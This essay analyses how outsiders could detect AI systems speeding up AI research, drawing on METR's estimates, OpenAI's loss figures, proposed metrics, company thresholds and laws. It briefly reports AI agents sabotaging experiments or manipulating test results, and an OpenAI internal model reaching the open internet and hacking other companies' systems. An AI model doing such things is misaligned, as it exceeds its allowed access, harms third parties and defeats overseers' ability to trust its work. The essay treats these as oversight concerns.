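Mythos Preview's score in April 2026 was also consistent with both a single step and a lasting acceleration. If progress became 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, the best model should have gained an extra 0.9 × 13.6 = 12.2 points a year. By April, about six months later, it would have been 6.1 points above the old line, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. This calculation is rough, because Anthropic fitted the line to models up to Opus 4.6, which came out after October 2025.

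If the single-step explanation were right, the best models in October 2026 should have been about 6 points above the old line, compared with about 12 points if the acceleration were lasting. Some of the missing scores came from unreleased models from the summer and autumn, and those scores favoured a lasting acceleration.

The unreleased models changed the estimated acceleration much less, from 1.7 to 1.9, and 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval. Outsiders therefore had a fairly good estimate of the size of the acceleration by 7 October, but much weaker grounds for believing it would last. The public scores were compatible with a doubling, so people who took them as proof that nothing had changed were overconfident.

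### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures cover only pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported how well each of the company's base models predicted code it had not trained on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test material as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code.

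The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability, *p*, to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all *N* tokens:

**Loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)**

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, was the first to produce a stream of important results on open mathematical problems.

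METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure is sensitive to the choice of starting model because the earlier rate was so low. The loss fell by only about 0.08 in the roughly three years between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, then by about another 0.15, to 0.76, in less than a year, which is more than five times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the comparison started with GPT-4, the earlier rate would be close to zero and the ratio could be almost any large number.

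OpenAI's models improved enormously during those flat years, mostly because of reasoning and better post-training, but the loss reflected almost none of that progress. The loss could just as easily exaggerate the recent acceleration. OpenAI's internal version of ECI suggests that it does, having risen only slightly faster than the whole field's. The two OpenAI measures don't contradict each other, because they cover different parts of building a model and different periods. But they don't justify concluding that OpenAI's research as a whole had become seven times as fast.

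The measurement itself may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress between those models and make the earlier rate look too low. However, this could not produce a sharp fall in 2026. Philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

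Comparing companies is harder still, because they use different tokenizers and training data. Microsoft avoided this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer. Its loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had not published comparable figures, so nobody outside the company could use this measure to check whether its research was speeding up.

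OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in computing, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. By contrast, METR's explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that AI was probably the main cause and faster growth in training compute was not. A falling loss can therefore show that models are improving faster without showing that AI has taken over more of the research.

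There is also no known loss at which AI could automate research. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He finds it conceivable that AI will bring a sudden wave of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, but no one can predict when from the loss figures alone.

### Public signals and inside evidence in 2026

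Scores on the harder public tests showed no sign of a doubled pace. In July, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that METR had let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best, Opus 4.8, improved an already very good solution by about 1.5%. At the end of the year, agents were still far from matching the best known results on InnovationEval and RSI Bench.

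| Date | What outsiders could see | What was happening inside |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic's AI R&D tests close to saturation; median self-reported uplift of 2 | AECI growing faster since October |
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview's scores, 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend | Staff had used an early version since 24 February |
| June and July | Eightfold rise in merged code; Kwa's estimate of uplift above 2; at most about 1.5% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun | Models of 15 July plausibly past Anthropic's early warning threshold |
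| 14 August | Anthropic's research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" | Private estimate just below 2 |
| 22 September | Estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 | METR six weeks into its assessment |
| 7 October | Estimated speed-up of 1.7 | Unreleased models bring the estimate to 1.9 |
| Autumn | Best result on InnovationEval 15% of the human gain | Anthropic staff report twelvefold uplift |
| 5 November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | |
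| 22 November | OpenAI's loss figures | AI contributing to the design of OpenAI's latest models |
| 2 December | RSI Bench, with a top score of 29.7% | |

Nobody knows whether Anthropic had reached assisted acceleration or, if it had, exactly when. The low end of METR's range, 1.3, would put the company well short of it. If METR's central estimate is right, mid-July is a reasonable guess for the date, because METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

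With that date for the onset, some public signals came before it and others after. Anthropic's older tests were close to saturation about eight months before the onset, and Mythos Preview's scores came out 99 days before it. Outsiders could not tell from either that a doubling was imminent. An outsider who waited for a published speed-up of 1.5 would have learned of the change on 22 September, 69 days after the onset. Waiting for 1.7 would have meant a delay of 84 days, and waiting for METR's estimate of about 2 would have meant 113.

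If the onset came in October instead, the September estimate was a few weeks early and METR's assessment a few weeks late. The onset date is uncertain, and a small change in it can turn this signal from a lag into a lead. The harder tests lag on either date. RSI Bench did not exist until 140 days after 15 July, and no model had come close to its ceiling by then. AI evidently did not need to match a good paper without help to speed up a laboratory this much.

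The evidence from OpenAI and Google is less clear than the evidence from Anthropic. OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but its broader index showed only a modest acceleration, and Google reported no significant speed-up in its research as a whole. The 2026 record therefore supports the view that the harder tests lagged at Anthropic, but it cannot establish how long such a lag would normally be.

### How much this says about full automation

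METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks and METR's view of them had changed several times as more information arrived. If the finding is right, faster research could produce better models, which would speed up research again.

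Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI R&D and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year. This assumes that the trend continues and that agents will take over planning and judgement about as smoothly as they took over coding. METR's main measurement provides little evidence about whether they will, because AECI consists largely of tasks that somebody else has already specified.

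The poor results on whole projects are more relevant to automated research than to assisted acceleration. As of December 2026, those tests could still give a useful warning, but it could come too late if Anthropic or OpenAI had an unreleased model that already passed them. METR's public findings include no InnovationEval or RSI Bench results for the models it saw.

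## Measurements that could warn earlier than public benchmarks

An easy benchmark is more useful for ruling out automation than for warning of it. An AI that fails a test of only the simplest parts of research almost certainly can't do the rest, but a forecaster learns very little if it passes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster puts the chance of full automation within a year at 20%. If automation is that close, the best model has a 95% chance of passing the benchmark. If it isn't, the model still has a 70% chance. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that automation is near, given a pass:

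**P(near | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 25%**

A pass raises the chance only from 20% to about 25%, because models would probably pass either way. A failure lowers it to 4%.

A hard test tells forecasters more when models pass it than when they fail, the reverse of an easy test. If models pass it 60% of the time when automation is near and 5% of the time when it isn't, a pass raises the chance that automation is near from 20% to 75%, while a failure lowers it only to about 10%. Once models pass the easy tests, forecasters need harder ones or a different kind of evidence.

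### Anthropic's case after its tests saturated

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. A company can support that argument with test results as long as its models fail the relevant tests. But most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

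The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

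Five of the 16 participants chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone to change their mind, but worried that people might feel more pressure in a private conversation than in a survey. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, because its main table was about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

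METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. Outsiders assessing an unreleased model would not have evidence from public use.

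METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also asked for measures that would change earlier, including algorithmic efficiency and spending on the different inputs to research.

### What a company could measure

In a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some come from experiments and staff surveys, and others from records of daily work or company spending. Chan and colleagues warn that many of the metrics lag because they measure automation that has already happened, but they class capability tests as leading indicators. The other timings in this table are rough inferences from what each metric records.

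| Metric | When it would probably move | Who has the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Before research changes, if run on each new model at once | The company; outside testers for released models | The choice of tasks can decide who wins |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | As research speeds up | The company; rough outside estimates | Larger training runs or better data may be the cause |
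| How researchers spend their time | As staff begin to delegate | The company | Company priorities change, and software misses thinking done away from a screen |
| Computing's share of R&D spending | During or after the change | The company | A larger training run raises it without any automation |
| AI permission lists | Before agents take over the work | The company | Staff grant exceptions or approve without looking |
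| AI's part in major decisions | Shortly before full automation | The company | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Number of researchers | Late, perhaps after full automation | The company; rough outside estimates | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | As agents get more important work | The company | The count falls if nobody looks |

The experiments would include the mixed teams that benchmarks leave out. Suppose people score 40 on a set of research tasks, AI scores 50 and people working with AI score 70. A benchmark would measure only the 50. The difference between 40 and 70 shows how much AI helps people, which is what matters for assisted acceleration. The difference between 50 and 70 shows how much people still add, and it must shrink to almost nothing for full automation. Such experiments are expensive and hard to compare over time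 because each group of people has different skills. A company could also choose tasks to get the result it wanted, since vague, lengthy problems favour mixed teams and clearly defined ones favour AI alone.

Records of how researchers spend their time would show what share of their work AI can speed up, which forecasters need to apply Amdahl's law. Software could classify a researcher's screen activity as writing code, designing experiments, instructing agents, checking their output and so on. If AI can speed up coding and running experiments, and these took 24 hours of a 40-hour week before agents arrived, the share is 60%. Later records would show how much of the saved time went into checking agents' output. A fall in the hours spent on planning would be especially informative, since OpenAI's staff had hardly begun to delegate planning in 2026. However, employees may not want their employer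 to record their screens, and hours spent are a poor guide to the quality of the work.

Spending is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues define the capital share as follows:

**Capital share = 100 × computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending**

A hypothetical company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%, even if AI does no more of the research than before. The metric can then rise only 11 more percentage points, so it has much the same problem as a saturated benchmark. Knowing how the company divides its computing power would help. If the part that runs its own agents grows faster than the part that serves customers, automation is a more likely explanation than ordinary growth.

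The number of researchers would probably be the last of these measurements to signal automation. People become more valuable while they do the last tasks that AI can't, so a company might keep hiring almost until full automation. Toner and colleagues add that AI could sideline employees before hiring and firing patterns change.

For warning of full automation, measuring AI's part in major decisions looks more promising. A company could add questions to the form that managers already sign before a large training run, asking whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendation with few changes. A rising number of yes answers would show agents moving into work that people have kept for themselves. But the answers would reveal a lot about company strategy, and managers may not want to admit how little they contributed.

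Permission lists might change even earlier, because a company has to let agents launch large training runs before they can do so routinely. However, the written rules may not match what happens in practice. For example, a rule that a person must approve every run provides little oversight if that person approves 200 a day.

Incidents in which AI tries to sabotage experiments or manipulate test results mainly show how much supervision agents need, so they are only indirect evidence of automation. The raw count can also be misleading. If incidents rise from 10 to 30 while agents do six times as much work, the rate has halved. A company with poor monitoring would also report fewer incidents than a careful one.

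Staff surveys are the cheapest source of evidence. METR (May 2026) called them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Chan and colleagues identify another problem, which could get worse as automation advances. Once AI does a task entirely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave the gain from automating it out of their answers.

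### Why no single number is enough

These figures might change little during the last stage of automation, even if research sped up dramatically. Chan and colleagues describe a laboratory that has automated most tasks but is still held back by one that depends on people, such as setting the research direction. By Amdahl's law, if agents work 100 times as fast as people, raising their share of the work from 95% to 99% makes the whole laboratory three times as fast. That four-point change could easily look like noise in a survey or a time sheet.

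Several weak signals can together be strong evidence. In the example at the start of this section, a pass on the easy benchmark raised the chance of automation from 20% to 25%. If two other signals are each twice as likely when automation is near, seeing both would raise the chance further, to about 58%. This calculation assumes that the signals are independent, but many of these metrics are not. A fall in the price of running agents could change how researchers spend their time, how computing power is used and what is on the permission lists all at once, without bringing full automation much closer.

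Companies could also make the existing benchmarks more useful by publishing scores when staff start using a model. This would cut the disclosure delay, *D*, to nearly zero. A benchmark could then lag only if the capability gap, *G*, were negative by more than the integration delay, *A*. Toner and colleagues list the gap between internal and public models among the indicators that would be easiest to collect now. For Claude Mythos Preview, publishing at first use would have brought the scores forward by 42 days. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, so the change might have saved far more time there. But early publication wouldn't make an easy test harder or show how people work with the model.

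### What the companies have promised

In October 2026, RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much AI research the companies had automated, how much computing power went to experiments directed by AI, or how much AI's ideas contributed to better models. OpenAI's autumn reports on its own agents covered some of this, but outsiders can't use one company's chosen figures to compare laboratories, or count on seeing the same figures next year.

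Companies have set thresholds for automated research, and these determine some of what outsiders hear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross its threshold. The first is full automation, with models able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is close to assisted acceleration. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest such rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause.

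Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would therefore produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. This is much more demanding than doubling what each researcher gets done. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers noticed that the earlier wording could mean either.

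Anthropic said in September that it had seen no sustained doubling attributable to AI. That statement can be read as using a stricter standard than the policy's, one that requires AI alone to account for the whole doubling.

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which the policy describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Anthropic promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a model this capable and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

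Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old. The August report came out on 14 August and described the company's position on 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already discussed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, which could be well after staff start using the model.

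The policy guarantees an outside review only if Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and heavily redacts the report. The guaranteed review would therefore come too late to warn of the crossing. Anthropic can invite reviewers sooner, as it did with METR, and the trust that oversees the company can demand a review.

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In the survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to such an engineer. Taken at face value, that result puts the model at or above High.

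Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs safeguards before deployment, while one rated Critical also needs them during development. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, which gives outsiders no date for learning about a model it does not release. Google DeepMind's framework also covers research automation and recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

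Promised safeguards may also fail to appear. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the protections it had promised for large-scale internal use. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. But METR later judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated research, so OpenAI's models have had some outside scrutiny on this point.

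### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can examine unreleased models and ask for records that nobody thought to publish. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic produced the strongest evidence of a doubled pace, despite Anthropic's redactions. Evaluators can also compare companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

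The main weakness is that the company controls access. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February Risk Report. It made no redactions, and it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would at least have noticed if the review had never been published. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive details.

Reviews can also be slow. METR began that one on 6 March and shared a draft with Anthropic on 14 April, but the public didn't see the result until May. If a laboratory's pace is doubling, the findings of a two-month review will be out of date by the time they are finished. A permanent evaluator with a standing set of measurements would be much faster than a new team that first has to work out what to ask for.

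The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed in August 2026 that the government place staff inside the companies. The staff would come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the institute wants Congress to fund with at least $84 million a year. Companies might find government evaluators harder to refuse than a nonprofit's, and could show them information too sensitive to publish. The public would then depend on the government to report important changes.

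### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both cover developers' internal use of their own frontier models. Developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company only has to describe its approach and follow it.

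The Institute for Progress says neither law requires figures on automated research. The laws also would not have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must treat the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. They must also tell the regulator, the EU's AI Office, how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing other models. The public may never see that information. It is also unclear how far the underlying AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and Toner and colleagues point out that the Act may not cover such use outside the EU.

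Even a strict quarterly report could be too slow. If staff are equally likely to start using a new model on any day of the quarter, the average wait for the next report is about 45 days, which is slightly longer than the public waited for Mythos Preview's scores. Quarterly reports would help most with models that a company holds back for many months or never releases. Delaney and colleagues recommend a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model, which would work better as a warning because it wouldn't have to wait for the end of the quarter.

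Two bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The second bill comes closest to a legal duty to warn of assisted acceleration, but its value would depend on what counts as "materially", because AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic when the bill appeared.

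### Secrecy, rivals and gaming

Companies object that these figures would help their competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's November assessment. The objection is much stronger for details rivals could copy, such as how a laboratory divides its computing power between agents and training, than for the fact that its pace has doubled, which shows rivals that a doubling is possible. Warning outsiders mostly requires information like the change in pace.

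Publishing only industry averages protects company secrets less than it seems to. If four companies contribute to an average, each can subtract its own figure and work out the average of the other three. Confidential reports to a government protect secrets better, and Toner and colleagues suggest combining detailed private reports with general public ones.

The Institute for Progress thinks the commercial risks are manageable because the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general technical facts already. They plausibly know the broad trends, but are less likely to know what is speeding up one laboratory. The institute accepts that some recent breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication.

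Even people who want more disclosure disagree about making it compulsory. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants with government experience said that companies were quite willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty might give company lawyers more say over what gets shared, and the list of required information could soon be out of date. The Institute for Progress opposes legal mandates for metrics on research automation, though it supports them for incidents and risk management. Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, acknowledges that outsiders now mostly rely on faith in the companies, but doubts that policymakers could design good standards.

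These are good arguments against writing all 14 metrics into law, but weaker ones against a brief requirement to report when staff start using a stronger model and how it scores on a few agreed tests. Such a rule would need little technical detail, and a regulator could change the tests as they saturated.

A measure becomes less reliable once decisions depend on it. If crossing a threshold brings expensive duties, a company has a reason to under-report its automation. It could keep a person's name on every decision, count agents' work as assistance or measure its speed-up against an unusually fast year. A company looking for investors might overstate its automation instead. Both could do this without lying, because there are many reasonable ways to define a task, a researcher or a speed-up.

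Evaluators can make this harder by checking measures against each other. If a company's permission list requires human approval for every large experiment, the time records should show people spending hours on those approvals. If people spend only seconds on them, the approvals are a formality. An evaluator with access to the original records could also choose some checks afterwards, so the company couldn't prepare for them. Nobody can do this with the summary figures companies publish voluntarily.
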